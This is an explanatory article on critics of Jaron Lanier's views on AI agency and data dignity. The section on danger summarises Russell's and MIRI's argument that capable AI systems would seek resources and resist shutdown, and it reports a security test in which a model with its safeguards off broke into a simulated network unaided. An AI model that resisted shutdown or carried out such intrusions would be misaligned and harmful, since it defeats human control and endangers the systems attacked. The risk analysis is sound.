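# Criticisms of Jaron Lanier's Views on AI and Data Dignity, with His Replies

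## What Lanier says about AI and payment for data

Jaron Lanier, born in 1960, is an American computer scientist, writer and musician known for his early work on virtual reality. For more than two decades he has argued that artificial intelligence is better thought of as a way of combining human work, and that it is not a new kind of being. He also thinks companies should credit and pay the people whose data contributes to their digital products, a proposal he calls data dignity. Both ideas have critics, and the arguments with them go back to 2000.

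Lanier enrolled at New Mexico State University at 13 and joined the video game company Atari at 23, according to UnHerd, a British magazine that interviewed him in May 2023. In the 1980s he built early virtual reality headsets and gloves. He also had a research job in a laboratory at MIT while still very young. He recalled in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a December 2025 podcast from Beauty At Work, that his boss there was Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who firmly believed that computers would come alive as a new species. Lanier has disagreed with that belief for much of his career, while working close to the field.

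Lanier has worked at Microsoft since 2006. His title, Prime Unifying Scientist in the Office of the Chief Technology Officer, is abbreviated to OCTOPUS, a joke about his interest in how cephalopods think. In Pangambam S's transcript of *StarTalk* (2026), the podcast of the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, Lanier describes an agreement that lets him speak his mind, and even criticise Microsoft, as long as he makes clear that he does not speak for the company. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which raises the question of his independence. When UnHerd asked him about this, he answered, "One is always somewhat compromised." His opinions do not fully match his employer's interests, since a company that builds large AI models would owe a good deal of money under data dignity.

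The disputes are about a handful of Lanier's works. "One Half a Manifesto" (2000) attacked the belief that computers are equivalent to people and will soon overtake them. "Digital Maoism" (2006) attacked enthusiasm for anonymous collective authorship, using Wikipedia as its main example. Lanier published the book *Who Owns the Future?* in 2013 and gave a talk, "The Myth of AI", in 2014. He wrote "A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society" (2018) and "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology" (2020) with the economist Glen Weyl. "There Is No A.I." combined his views on AI and payment for data and applied them to chatbots. It appeared in The New Yorker on 20 April 2023, according to his website.

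### The techniques and the myth

Lanier objects that the term "AI" names both a set of techniques, such as programs that recognise faces or prove theorems, and a story in which these techniques are steps towards a new form of life that will inevitably become smarter than people and take over. He wants to drop only the story. As he put it in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), "The mythology is the problem, not the algorithms." He has worked with such techniques himself, as chief scientist of a face-recognition company that Google bought, and in 2025 he told The Creative Process, an interview podcast, that he loves the use of AI to find new proteins for medicine.

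He thinks the story does practical damage. Researchers who believe it promise too much, investors lose patience, and funding collapses in what the field calls an AI winter. Users who believe it defer to recommendations they can't check. A company that recommends films or partners learns from people's choices, but most of those people have already been following its recommendations, so nobody can tell whether the company is measuring their tastes or its own influence on them. He uses the example of killer drones to argue that the story also directs fear away from the machinery that does the physical harm. He still considers the technology dangerous, and told UnHerd, "I think we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code."

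The damage that matters most for data dignity is economic, and Lanier's example is automatic translation. By his account, researchers spent about three decades looking for a compact algorithm that could use two dictionaries to translate one language into the other. They had reason to try, because Noam Chomsky's linguistics suggested that language has a small and elegant core, but nobody succeeded. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere instead gathered a very large collection of translations that people had already made, and wrote programs that matched each phrase in a new document with phrases in the collection. The results were clumsy but very useful. Such a collection is an early case of training data, the text, images and other examples from which a model learns.

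A collection of translations soon goes out of date because slang, news and references change daily. The companies that run machine translation services must therefore keep gathering new translations, which they take from the web without telling or paying the translators. Meanwhile, translators' pay and prospects decline. Lanier rejects the comparison with buggy-whip makers that people often use to dismiss this kind of loss. Nobody needed buggy whips once there were cars, he argues, but the services that take translators' income cannot run without their work.

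He also considers the reply that translators receive free and cheap services in return. He calls this an informal benefit and thinks it inadequate. A musician who lives from one gig to the next earns nothing on the day a child falls ill. Savings, property and regular employment are meant to support people on such days, which free translation does not do.

The example clearly shows that an apparently independent machine can depend on people whom its users never see, but it is weaker evidence of what their work is worth. Lanier gave no figures for how much fresh translation a service needs, or how fast it would get worse without any, and a translator whose phrase also appears in a thousand other documents has little bargaining power. Still, the example explains why he considers the myth harmful, since a company that presents its service as a freestanding intelligence has to leave the translators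 out of its account. He compares the arrangement to a priesthood that has people build pyramids for a god and keeps the proceeds.

Lanier means "there is no AI" more literally at some times than at others. At his most careful, he presents it as a choice between two ways of seeing the technology. One can regard ChatGPT as a thing by itself, as Minsky would have, or as part of a larger network that includes people, which is how the mathematician Norbert Wiener described computers in the mid-twentieth century. On Beauty At Work, Lanier said that "there's no absolute truth to one or the other", and that he prefers Wiener's view because it has better consequences.

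At other times he makes flat factual claims about how the programs work. He told UnHerd that the GPT programs "don't actually represent ideas", and NAB Amplify, a trade publication for broadcasters, quotes him telling the physicist Brian Greene that "There's no entity." Evidence could show these claims to be false without refuting his argument from consequences, so Lanier and his critics can easily end up arguing about different things.

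### Siren servers and two-way links

Data dignity began as an argument about the internet in general. Lanier opens *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) by observing that people have got used to treating information as free. He thinks this is sustainable while most of the economy still consists of other things. But as software takes over more of manufacturing, transport and health care, he expects more of the economy's value to take the form of information, leaving people who give theirs away with less and less to sell.

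The winners in such an economy are what he calls siren servers, powerful computer networks whose owners profit by gathering other people's data without paying for it. Spirituality & Practice's review *Who Owns the Future?* gives Facebook and Google as examples. The historian of computing George Dyson adds Apple and Amazon in his introduction to Dyson and Lanier's *Share the Digital Wealth*, an extract from the book. Lanier contrasts Kodak, which once employed more than 140,000 people, with Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars in 2012. He thinks that the millions of people who post the photographs also do some of the work that makes Instagram valuable, and that the company's accounts leave them out.

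In 2013 Lanier's remedy was micropayments, very small payments made each time somebody uses a piece of information. He told Nieman Lab, in *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments* (2013), that the result would be a freelance economy in which people earn "not just income but also wealth". The distinction addresses his worry about the musician with the sick child, because work that keeps earning small sums for years is closer to a pension or a house than to a one-time fee, which is gone once spent.

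Paying people whenever others use their work requires knowing whose work it is, and Lanier borrowed an idea for this from Ted Nelson, who started a project called Xanadu in 1960, well before the web. An ordinary web link runs one way. The author of page A can link to page B, but nothing on page B shows the link, and if somebody copies page B, the copy doesn't show its source. Nelson wanted any two linked documents to point to each other. According to a New York Times article that Mishra quotes on his blog, such links would have preserved a record of where a piece of writing came from, and Nelson planned to add a system of micropayments.

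Lanier thinks the web's designers made an expensive mistake when they left this out, because companies could then grow rich by working out the missing connections themselves. A passage from the book in Bookforum's *Data Mined* says that social networks like Facebook were created partly to do this. At a London talk that Grossman describes in *Counterfactuals*, Lanier also suggested that a tiny charge for each email, which some people proposed in the 1990s to stop spam, would have got everyone used to paying for things online, and that people might now be earning money from what they produce.

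By 2018 Lanier and Weyl were using the phrase "data dignity" and had added to the proposal organisations that would bargain over data on behalf of many people at once.

### "There Is No A.I."

The 2023 essay applies all this to large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Three months earlier, in *Oy, AI*, an article for the Jewish magazine Tablet, Lanier had described them as programs that use massive statistical tables to mash up what people write. In the New Yorker essay, he asks readers to treat such a model as a tool and as a new form of social collaboration among everyone whose writing and pictures went into it. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), the summary of a talk he gave at Berkeley about the essay, calls this an inversion of figure and ground. People usually see the model as the participant and the data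 as background, and he wants them to see the contributors as the participants.

The practical part of the proposal depends on provenance, a record or estimate of whose work a given output came from. Lanier would have a computer calculate which contributions influenced the output most. If somebody asked for an animated film of their children in a world of talking cats, in the style of an oil painting, the calculation might find that a few painters, cat portraitists and voice actors had been essential. Those people would get credit and perhaps money. He does not promise payment to everybody whose sentences helped train a model in grammar.

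He also expects provenance to help with safety. He told UnHerd that when a chatbot behaves strangely, the right explanation would be that it was parodying a soap opera or a piece of fan fiction, and that an engineer who knew which one would have something specific to work on.

The 2013 scheme relied on two-way links, which software records when one document refers to another. A language model does not keep its sources separate in this way. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings little by little in response to many texts, so anyone who wants to know whose work lies behind a sentence has to estimate it afterwards. Researchers have methods for doing this, called data attribution, but estimating what is owed is very different from looking it up, and much of the later argument about practicality depends on that difference.

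Lanier's view of AI and his view of payment support each other. If a model consists of people's contributions, there are particular people to name, and a company that can name them can pay them. There would be little reason to ask whom to pay if the model's output came from the mind of a new creature.

Yet Lanier could be right that AI is a collaboration among people and wrong that they should be paid for their data, or the reverse. Even if an AI system is an agent with goals of its own, its training data came from people, who might still deserve payment, just as a teacher deserves a salary for teaching a pupil who goes on to think independently. And even if a model is only a collaboration, so is Wikipedia, whose contributors are unpaid. To justify payment, Lanier needs a reason why contributors should have money as well as thanks, which he tries to supply with his argument about informal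 benefits, and a way to measure what each of them contributed. A criticism of either view, such as that AI systems have agency or that the payments would never work, therefore doesn't refute the other.

### The interviews of 2026

Lanier's favourite comparison for a large language model is Wikipedia. Boran (2026) reports in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, a column on Lanier's May 2026 StarTalk interview, that he described both as vast documents by many people, though the model's contributors are less visible and had much less choice about taking part. Engineers like to call a model a black box, he said, but anyone who opens it finds people inside, in the form of the data they made. He believes that problems of security, quality and false answers would become manageable if engineers looked at them this way. The programme's own page, *Fixing the Internet with Jaron Lanier*,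 gives the economic conclusion that data originates with people and somebody should compensate them for it.

In the second part of his Beauty At Work conversation, released in January 2026, Lanier said he prefers the Talmud to Wikipedia as a model. In the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law and commentary, each generation's remarks have their own place on the page, so a reader can see at once which words come from ancient Babylon and which from the Middle Ages. The scribes kept the voices apart even though writing was expensive and a merged text would have been cheaper. Wikipedia merges its authors into one anonymous voice, and Lanier thinks AI companies, all of which train on Wikipedia, picked up the habit.

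He has also become more definite about what people would do for a living. On a May 2026 podcast, summarised in Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, he called universal basic income unstable and proposed an economy in which people earn money from what they contribute to AI. This assumes that AI will keep needing new contributions, but engineers often tell him that they already have all the data they need. He replies that they can believe this only if they also believe that nobody will ever again be creative in a way they have not foreseen, which he considers a terrible thing to believe. This is a good answer to the claim that the existing data is complete, but it does not settle how many people could earn a living by adding to it.

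Critics have made three main objections. The first is that the payments are impractical, because nobody can trace an output to its contributors well enough or cheaply enough to pay them. The New York Journal of Books review of *Who Owns the Future?* had already dismissed the case for micropayments as "hand waving". The second is that Lanier, in denying that AI systems are agents, underestimates what they can do and how dangerous they could become. The third is that his humanism is romantic. Lucas uses that word in *Xanadu as Phalanstery*, an essay in the New Left Review, for an outlook that puts the creative individual at the centre of technology.

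## The dispute since 2000 over AI agency and danger

Critics began to accuse Lanier of underestimating AI after he accused his colleagues of overestimating it. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) listed six beliefs he found common among technologists and called them "cybernetic totalism". The first was that patterns of information offer the best way to understand reality, and the last was that computers would outgrow people and take control of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. He called the essay half a manifesto because a full one would also have described the digital culture he liked.

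### Half a manifesto and half an argument

Lanier's case against the last prediction was mainly about software. Chips were getting about twice as fast for the same price every year and a half, a trend known as Moore's law, but he thought programs were improving much more slowly. In his example, an old laptop had needed about an hour to index its files, while a newer, much faster one had to run overnight. The disk had grown faster than the connection to it, and many tasks take more than twice as long when the amount of data doubles. He also wrote that programs are brittle, in that they break before they bend, and joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the robots.

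Another of Lanier's arguments would apply however much software improved. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that a computer that fooled the judge had in effect reached human standing. Lanier pointed out that the judge might have sunk to the computer's level. He saw this happening whenever Americans borrowed money they did not need in order to improve their credit ratings, which simple programs calculate.

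Lanier agreed that technology would soon bring huge and sudden changes, but he thought that particular people would be responsible for them. He wrote in the essay, "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility," a sentence that appears again in Edge's *Man Versus Machine* (2008).

The credit ratings show what he had in mind. A bank clerk who says that the computer refused a loan is hiding a decision that people at the bank made when they chose the program. Still, the sentence equates a fact about machines with a failing in people, and either can exist without the other. A dog decides for itself where to run, and its owner is still responsible when it bites someone. AI agency is the capacity to choose actions that advance a goal, whether or not the machine is conscious. A machine could likewise have that capacity while its makers remained fully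 responsible for what it did.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose forecasts were among Lanier's main targets, replied the following summer in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He said that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulties in one's own work. He recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome did not believe that anyone could finish it in 15 years. As evidence that software was improving too, he compared a $5,000 speech recognition program from 1985, which had a 1,000-word vocabulary, with a $50 program from 2001, which had a 100,000-word vocabulary. He admitted that programmers' productivity was doubling only about every six years, while the value for money of processors was doubling every year, but he said that productivity was still growing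 exponentially.

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier had questioned whether such trends predict anything, or whether people were drawing lines through milestones they had picked themselves. Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer as he added more points. He argued that any one technology slows down as it nears its limits, and engineers then move to another, as they did from vacuum tubes to transistors.

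Kurzweil also denied that he was waiting for clever software to appear by magic. He expected researchers to copy the human brain's methods region by region, and cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. He thought programs could avoid brittleness by organising themselves as neural networks do. He expected that by 2020 a thousand dollars would buy enough computing power to match a brain, and that the software would follow around 2030.

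Today's large language models are neural networks, and their progress fits Kurzweil's forecast much better than Lanier's picture of a future in which software stays mediocre. But developers achieved this progress by training the models on an enormous amount of human writing, and brain scans contributed little. Neither Kurzweil's plan nor Lanier's essay included a role for the people who did that writing, although Lanier later put them at the centre of his view of AI.

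Kurzweil said much less about responsibility. He agreed that humanity's destiny was in its own hands, and added that he counted technology as part of "our hands". Counting technology this way does little to address Lanier's complaint, because it makes it harder to say which people are responsible for what the technology does.

### Consciousness and ability

Lanier and Kurzweil both accepted that nobody can measure consciousness from outside. Lanier imagined each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around everything that deserves respect and rights, and he left computers outside his own, ultimately as a matter of faith. Kurzweil asked whether he would put neurons inside it, since computers could already imitate clusters of them accurately. He also repeated the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that Lanier was a "closet Searlean", a reference to the philosopher John Searle, who had argued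 that a computer could manipulate words correctly without understanding them.

Lanier returned to the subject in 2008, in a filmed conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks a superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The blog post *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008) lists their topics, which ranged from whether people are machines to Clippy, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office, as a pure expression of AI culture.

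A later blog post, *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, contains a transcript of the part about consciousness. Yudkowsky asked Lanier whether he would have lost or gained something if somebody turned up tomorrow with a full explanation of consciousness. Lanier called the question absurd. "I don't think consciousness works," he said, meaning that it is not a mechanism, though he quickly added that he did not know what it was. Yudkowsky asked how someone ignorant about consciousness could be so sure that nobody would ever explain it. Lanier answered that consciousness is in a class by itself because an illusion is also an experience, so calling experience an illusion does not get rid of it.

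This is a reason to think that consciousness might resist the methods that work on other things, but it does not settle what a machine without consciousness could do. A chess program can beat its programmer whether or not it experiences anything, and a program that planned well enough could likewise achieve its goals despite human opposition. A person can therefore agree with both Lanier about experience and Yudkowsky about danger. Later in the conversation, Yudkowsky said that people would like an AI to cure AIDS and stop ageing, but that it was more important for the AI not to annihilate them.

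### Killer drones and human hands

By 2014 Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning that AI was an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Lanier responded in "The Myth of AI" with a thought experiment in which somebody invents a cheap killer drone that anyone can make on a 3-D printer. In one scenario, disaffected teenagers or terrorists launch so many of the drones that nobody can find them all. In the other, an AI program takes over the printers and does the same thing.

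The drones are equally deadly in both cases. Lanier concluded that the problem lies in the actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world, and that even a random process with enough drones could do the same harm. He argued that policy should therefore try to stop the drones from spreading. He called the worry about algorithms "a massive misdirection". He said that no algorithm of the time was good enough to run such an attack, and that talking about one let people in technology avoid an uncomfortable political question of how society should control dangerous devices.

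This is sensible advice about drones. A rule that keeps the drones off the market protects people from both teenagers and programs, and the police can enforce it without a theory of machine minds. But Lanier reached his general conclusion by assuming that the program does exactly what the teenagers do. People who fear AI expect a capable program to do things that teenagers could not, such as finding a weapon that nobody had thought to control.

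Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, objected to this directly, though only in an aside to MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He compared Lanier's claim to saying that humans dominate the Earth because of their hands, when the real cause is their intelligence. Chimpanzees also have hands, and strong ones, but humans dominate them because humans worked out how to use their hands to make spears, fences and guns. A clever being can add to its actuators, so nobody can list them all in advance.

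A defender of Lanier could argue that intelligence always has to act through something, so controls on drones, or on laboratories that make DNA to order, would also hinder a hostile program. This is a good reason to have such controls, but it does not support the claim that the AI component would matter little, since a more intelligent opponent is better at getting around them.

### What the objective leaves out

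Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, joined the discussion later than most. He answered the sceptics in general and did not name Lanier. He began by warning against confident claims of impossibility. His example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

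Russell's main concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, which requires neither consciousness nor ill will. The kind of system he had in mind has a utility function, a rule from its designer that gives every possible outcome a score. For each action *a*, the system calculates an expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

For each action, the system multiplies the score U of each outcome *o* by the probability P that the action leads to it, and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total. A more capable system makes better predictions and considers more actions, but it still uses the scores the designer supplied.

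Those scores may not match what people value, because human values are very hard to pin down. Russell then pointed out that a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect itself and gather materials and computing power, because staying on and having more resources help with almost any task. It needs no survival instinct for this, because it cannot finish its work if somebody switches it off. MIRI's example is a system whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It could use any amount of hardware and would have a reason to get rid of people who might interfere.

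Finally, Russell argued that if a system can change *n* features of the world but its designer scores it on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because even a tiny gain in the scored features outweighs any loss in the rest. If people care about one of the unscored features, the result can be terrible. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

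If a van has to make a delivery 60 km away, the trip takes 120 minutes at 30 km/h, 60 minutes at 60 km/h and 30 minutes at 120 km/h. A planner scored only on time will pick 120 km/h, the most dangerous of these speeds, without any intent to hurt anyone. A cleverer planner would be more dangerous, because it might find a way to make the van go 180 km/h and cut the trip to 20 minutes.

The designer could add a penalty for danger to the score. If the penalties were 0, 10 and 100 minutes at the three original speeds, the totals would be 120, 70 and 130 minutes, and the planner would choose 60 km/h. But the designer has to think to include danger, as well as noise, worn tyres and everything else that people care about but seldom write down.

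Lanier's approach works well for the van. A device that limits its speed to 60 km/h is a control on the actuator, and it protects pedestrians even if nobody corrects the score. It works because the designer knows which machine the planner controls and what can go wrong with it. Russell was worried about a system with an internet connection, which could reach billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure, and nobody could fit a limiter to all of those.

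Russell wanted AI researchers to change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values. He did not ask for regulation of basic research. In a later answer for Edge he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions", and suggested that machines could learn human values from people's behaviour and from what people have written and filmed. His proposal therefore depends on the same human record as Lanier's data dignity, although he did not discuss paying anyone for it.

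### Lanier's reply in 2023

Lanier's own fears are about what people might do with the technology. *Will AI make us crazy?* (Stover, 2023) quotes a March 2023 Guardian interview in which he said people might use technology to become "mutually unintelligible" and "die through insanity, essentially". According to Futurism's *Insanity Nexus*, he also said in that interview that AI could make fake news faster, cheaper and on a greater scale, and that this might lead to extinction. An announcement of one of his television interviews, Semafor's *Bottom Line* (2023), has the line "Humanity has nothing to fear", a misleading summary of his views.

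Lanier gave his fullest defence in May 2023 to Florence Read of UnHerd. He said people could use the new technologies to destroy themselves, but that seeing AI as a human collaboration was "equally valid, but actionable". He had not signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development because he thought it still treated the technology as an alien entity. He asked how anyone would decide on the right regulation for an alien, or define the harm it did.

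Lanier compared AI with the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner whose flight correction module was involved in two crashes that killed hundreds of people. He thought the module itself was probably useful, and blamed the way Boeing sold it, withheld information about it and trained pilots to use it. He expects something similar if companies tell people that a chatbot is an intelligent companion they should trust.

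Lanier was answering an interviewer, not Russell, and his reply addresses only part of Russell's argument. Describing the delivery planner as a collaboration among the drivers and mapmakers whose records it uses does not change the score, so the planner will still choose 120 km/h. Provenance can lead an engineer to the story that a chatbot is imitating, but it would not help much here, because the van's speed comes from the score and no contributor set an example of it.

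Large language models can go wrong in both ways. Developers first train them to predict human text and then commonly reward them for completing tasks. Lanier's description of the models as a mash-up fits the first stage much better than the second.

Lanier's framing is useful because it directs attention to the people who wrote the score and sold the van without a limiter. Russell's argument alone would not be enough for a regulator to know whom to question. But the Boeing comparison holds only if well-trained pilots with a working switch can take back control. If Russell is right about self-preservation, a sufficiently capable AI system would have a reason to stop people from doing that. Lanier did not say why this would be wrong, so his reply is better as advice on managing AI than as an answer to Russell.

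### Two results from late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

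Lanier's claim that language models do not represent ideas is hard to reconcile with this. Every human proof also builds on earlier mathematics, so calling this one a mash-up doesn't identify anything the programs cannot do. His view of AI as collaboration fits better, because Claude learned from what generations of mathematicians had written and Alpöge steered it part of the way.

The speed of progress would also have surprised some of Lanier's critics. In 2014 MIRI cited a survey of leading AI scientists whose median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. Muehlhauser thought later dates deserved more weight than the scientists gave them.

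The proof is weak evidence of danger, though. Lean accepts only correct proofs, so the objective leaves out very little that mathematicians care about, and Russell's problem hardly arises.

A security test bears more directly on the argument about actuators. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a simulated company network unaided in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and the model did original security research. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because the model's safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

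OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Unless the setup error helped only the newer models, the difference came from the model's skill, the component Lanier had called unimportant in 2014. The models used no special device that a government could have banned. The result also counts against the belief, reported by Boran, that looking at the people inside a model makes security manageable, because original research includes something that no contributor had already written down.

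The test only partly supports Russell's argument. GPT-6.2 Astra planned and carried out a long attack, but it was pursuing the task it had been given, so the result is no evidence that it would seek resources or resist a shutdown for its own purposes. Lanier could fairly point out that people chose the target and ran the model without its safeguards. They would be responsible if they did the same to a real company, but the attack's success would still depend largely on the model's ability.

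## Reviews of Lanier's books and payment schemes, 2006 to 2022

Lanier defended authors against crowds much as he defended people against machines. *Digital Maoism* (Lanier, 2006) begins with his own Wikipedia entry, which called him a film director because he had once made a short experimental film that he hoped nobody would watch again. Whenever somebody corrected the entry, the error returned within a day, and reporters had twice asked him about his film career.

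### The individual voice

Lanier objected less to the mistake than to people treating Wikipedia's merged, anonymous text as an authority, though he thought the site itself was a reasonable experiment. Readers can judge a text better if they know who wrote it and where it appeared. He wrote that calling him a filmmaker would have made sense as irony on a website devoted to destroying cinema, but was simply wrong in an encyclopedia.

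Lanier agreed that groups are sometimes cleverer than their members. When a class of students guesses how many jellybeans are in a jar, the guesses vary widely but the average is usually very close. He thought this works when the group has not chosen its own question, when the quality of the answer can be measured simply, such as by a single number, and when individuals control the quality of the information the group relies on. A biography doesn't meet the second condition, because no number measures how good it is.

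The essay also contained an early version of his economic argument. He argued that Google News had a more secure future than most of the reporters whose work it collected, and summed this up as "The aggregator is richer than the aggregated."

Edge published replies to Lanier from more than a dozen people, and several thought he had misdescribed Wikipedia. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded it with Larry Sanger, wrote that he had no particular faith in collectives and that individuals wrote the articles, using their own judgement. Sanger also rejected the idea that an averaged view beats an expert's, but he admired Wikipedia as a way to organise enormous amounts of labour. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg pointed to the "talk pages" where writers argue about an article in public. The internet writer Clay Shirky dismissed "hive mind" as a catchphrase, in a passage quoted in the Institute for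 the Future of the Book's *shirky (and others) respond to lanier's "digital maoism"*. Rushkoff (2006), in *Response to Jaron Lanier's Digital Maoism*, was kinder, and thought Lanier wanted to keep collective activity in check without condemning it.

Wales and the others made the stronger argument about how Wikipedia works. The site keeps a history of every edit, so a patient reader can find out which account wrote a sentence, which is a form of the provenance that Lanier now wants from AI companies. But many of the accounts are pseudonymous, and the article itself doesn't show who wrote what, so his point about what an ordinary reader sees still holds.

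Lanier returned to the subject that December in *Beware the Online Collective* (Lanier, 2006). He worried that anonymous crowds online could turn into mobs, and recalled how mean he became when he left an anonymous comment on a blog. He named no critic and did not answer Wales's objection. Anonymous cruelty is a real problem, but it is separate from whether Wikipedia's authors lose their voices.

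Lanier's book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) extended the defence of individuals to music and software. In a set of questions and answers about the book, also titled *You are not a gadget*, he said that crowds are good at reconciling many people's wishes, as in setting a price or electing a politician, but bad at imagination. He argued that creative work needs a period of privacy, just as cells need walls and academics keep their results to themselves until they publish. As evidence, he said that a crowd of programmers had produced Linux, a free operating system descended from the Unix of the 1970s, while a closed company had produced the iPhone.

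### What reviewers meant by "romantic"

Reviewers often called this outlook romantic, though not always as a complaint. Brabazon (2010), in *Book of the week*, found a "romantic core" in Lanier's remark that you have to be somebody before you can share yourself, and defended him against readers who might dismiss it as the talk of an old hippy. Rob Lucas also used the word descriptively in the New Left Review.

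Michael Agger criticized Lanier in Slate's *The Geek Freaks*, calling him "a Romantic snob" who believed in individual genius and did not want to compete for attention on a much bigger web. He thought Lanier was nostalgic for the handmade homepages of the 1990s, and told him, "The Web hasn't lost flavor; you've lost flavor." Agger also cited a British study as evidence against Lanier's belief that file sharing had left musicians unable to make a living unless they were stars. The study found that artists' total revenue had increased and that most of it now came from live performances.

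Brabazon thought Lanier's claim that recent pop music was all "retro" showed only that he had stopped hearing new music. She also objected that he attacked "digital socialists" without asking what happens when digital capitalists stay in power.

City Journal called such judgements of modern culture subjective and even elitist, and listed successful open-source products that Lanier had overlooked, including Firefox, WordPress, Apache and Android. Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2010), a longer version of the same criticism, also answered his complaint that new culture merely mashes up the old. It argued that Led Zeppelin's first album was practically a tribute to the blues, and that nobody thinks less of the album for that.

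Lanier answered the general charge in *Frequently Asked Questions* on his website, where he called his critics "often stealthy pessimists", saying they treated the average person as a consumer of files. He expected most people to be creative enough to make a living with "their brains and hearts". Asked whether he was an older techie clinging to influence, he replied that he would flatter younger people if he did not respect them.

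This is a good answer to being called a "snob", since snobs do not usually expect most people to be talented. It doesn't support his claims about music or open-source software, which could be wrong however highly he thinks of people. It also makes his economics more important, because somebody has to pay most people if they are to live by their creativity.

### Charging for every use

Lanier had already proposed universal micropayments in his 2010 book, but he told the librarian Jessamyn West that it did not go into great detail about how to get there. He guessed that it might take 100 years (West, 2010, *Jaron Lanier Interview*). *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) contained a much fuller plan. It had many admirers and helped him win the 2014 Peace Prize of the German Book Trade, but it annoyed supporters of free markets.

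In *Jaron Lanier's Strange Fantasy*, Jerry Brito (2013) asked who would pay whom for a repost. Under Lanier's scheme, a person who reposts a message would presumably pay its author, but Brito thought the author might well owe the reposter for bringing the message a larger audience. Someone would also have to set the price. Lanier had written that prices "might be centrally regulated", and Brito did not see how a regulator would do better than the central planners whose failures Lanier acknowledged. The plan required government-issued online identification, which Brito thought officials could abuse.

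An interviewer for Nieman Lab had asked Lanier almost the same question two weeks earlier: who would receive the money if he shared a link to a newspaper article? Lanier answered that payments would go from person to person, but he did not say which person would pay, and he went on to talk about economic growth.

Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, thought the scheme would do more harm the better it worked. In his Techdirt article *Jaron Lanier's Ignorance Of History, Basic Economics And Efficiency Is Getting Ridiculous*, he argued that charging for every use of information would mean people shared it less and benefited less from it. Suppose a photograph costs one cent to see, and a thousand people would each get half a cent's worth of pleasure from it. None of them will look at it, so the photographer earns nothing and $5 worth of pleasure is lost, although showing them the picture would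 have cost almost nothing.

Lanier gave his best answer to this in his interview with West. He said people do not sleep in the nearest empty house, even when it would be more convenient than going home, because they have accepted that everyone does better if they put off some gratification. The comparison is imperfect because a stranger asleep in a house stops the owner from using the bed, whereas a thousand people can look at a photograph without interfering with one another. It works better for photographs that nobody has taken yet, since a photographer who cannot earn a living may take fewer of them. Masnick is right about the downside of charging for existing work, but neither he nor Lanier estimated how much new work the charges would pay for.

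Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology, had doubted in The Washington Post that taxi drivers who lost their jobs to self-driving cars would be owed anything unless they had helped to make the maps. Lanier told Nieman Lab that streets keep changing, so the cars would need fresh data, and that the price of each report of a new pothole should rise as fewer people supplied them. He may be right, but by his own account only a few people would supply these reports, and he said that cabbies would "have to be doing other things".

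Morozov also thought that money would spoil the motives of Wikipedia's volunteers. Lanier replied that readers and writers would pay each other without a central company. This would prevent Wikipedia from becoming a business, but volunteers might still feel differently about a hobby once strangers were paying them for it.

### Twenty-eight dollars each

Brito also doubted that the payments would add up to much. If Instagram's users had received all the money from its $1 billion sale to Facebook, he wrote, they would have had only $28 each. His figure is roughly right, since Instagram had about 30 million users when the companies announced the deal in April 2012, which works out to $33 each. As a source of income it would be smaller still, since $28 earns $1.40 a year at 5% interest.

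But a sale price is a guess about a company's future profits. Instagram carried no advertising in 2012, and the price leaves out anything it later earned beyond what Facebook expected. An average also hides the difference between a popular photographer and someone who posts one picture. Lanier was proposing small payments that would add up over a lifetime, with much of the money coming from other users, rather than a single payment from one company.

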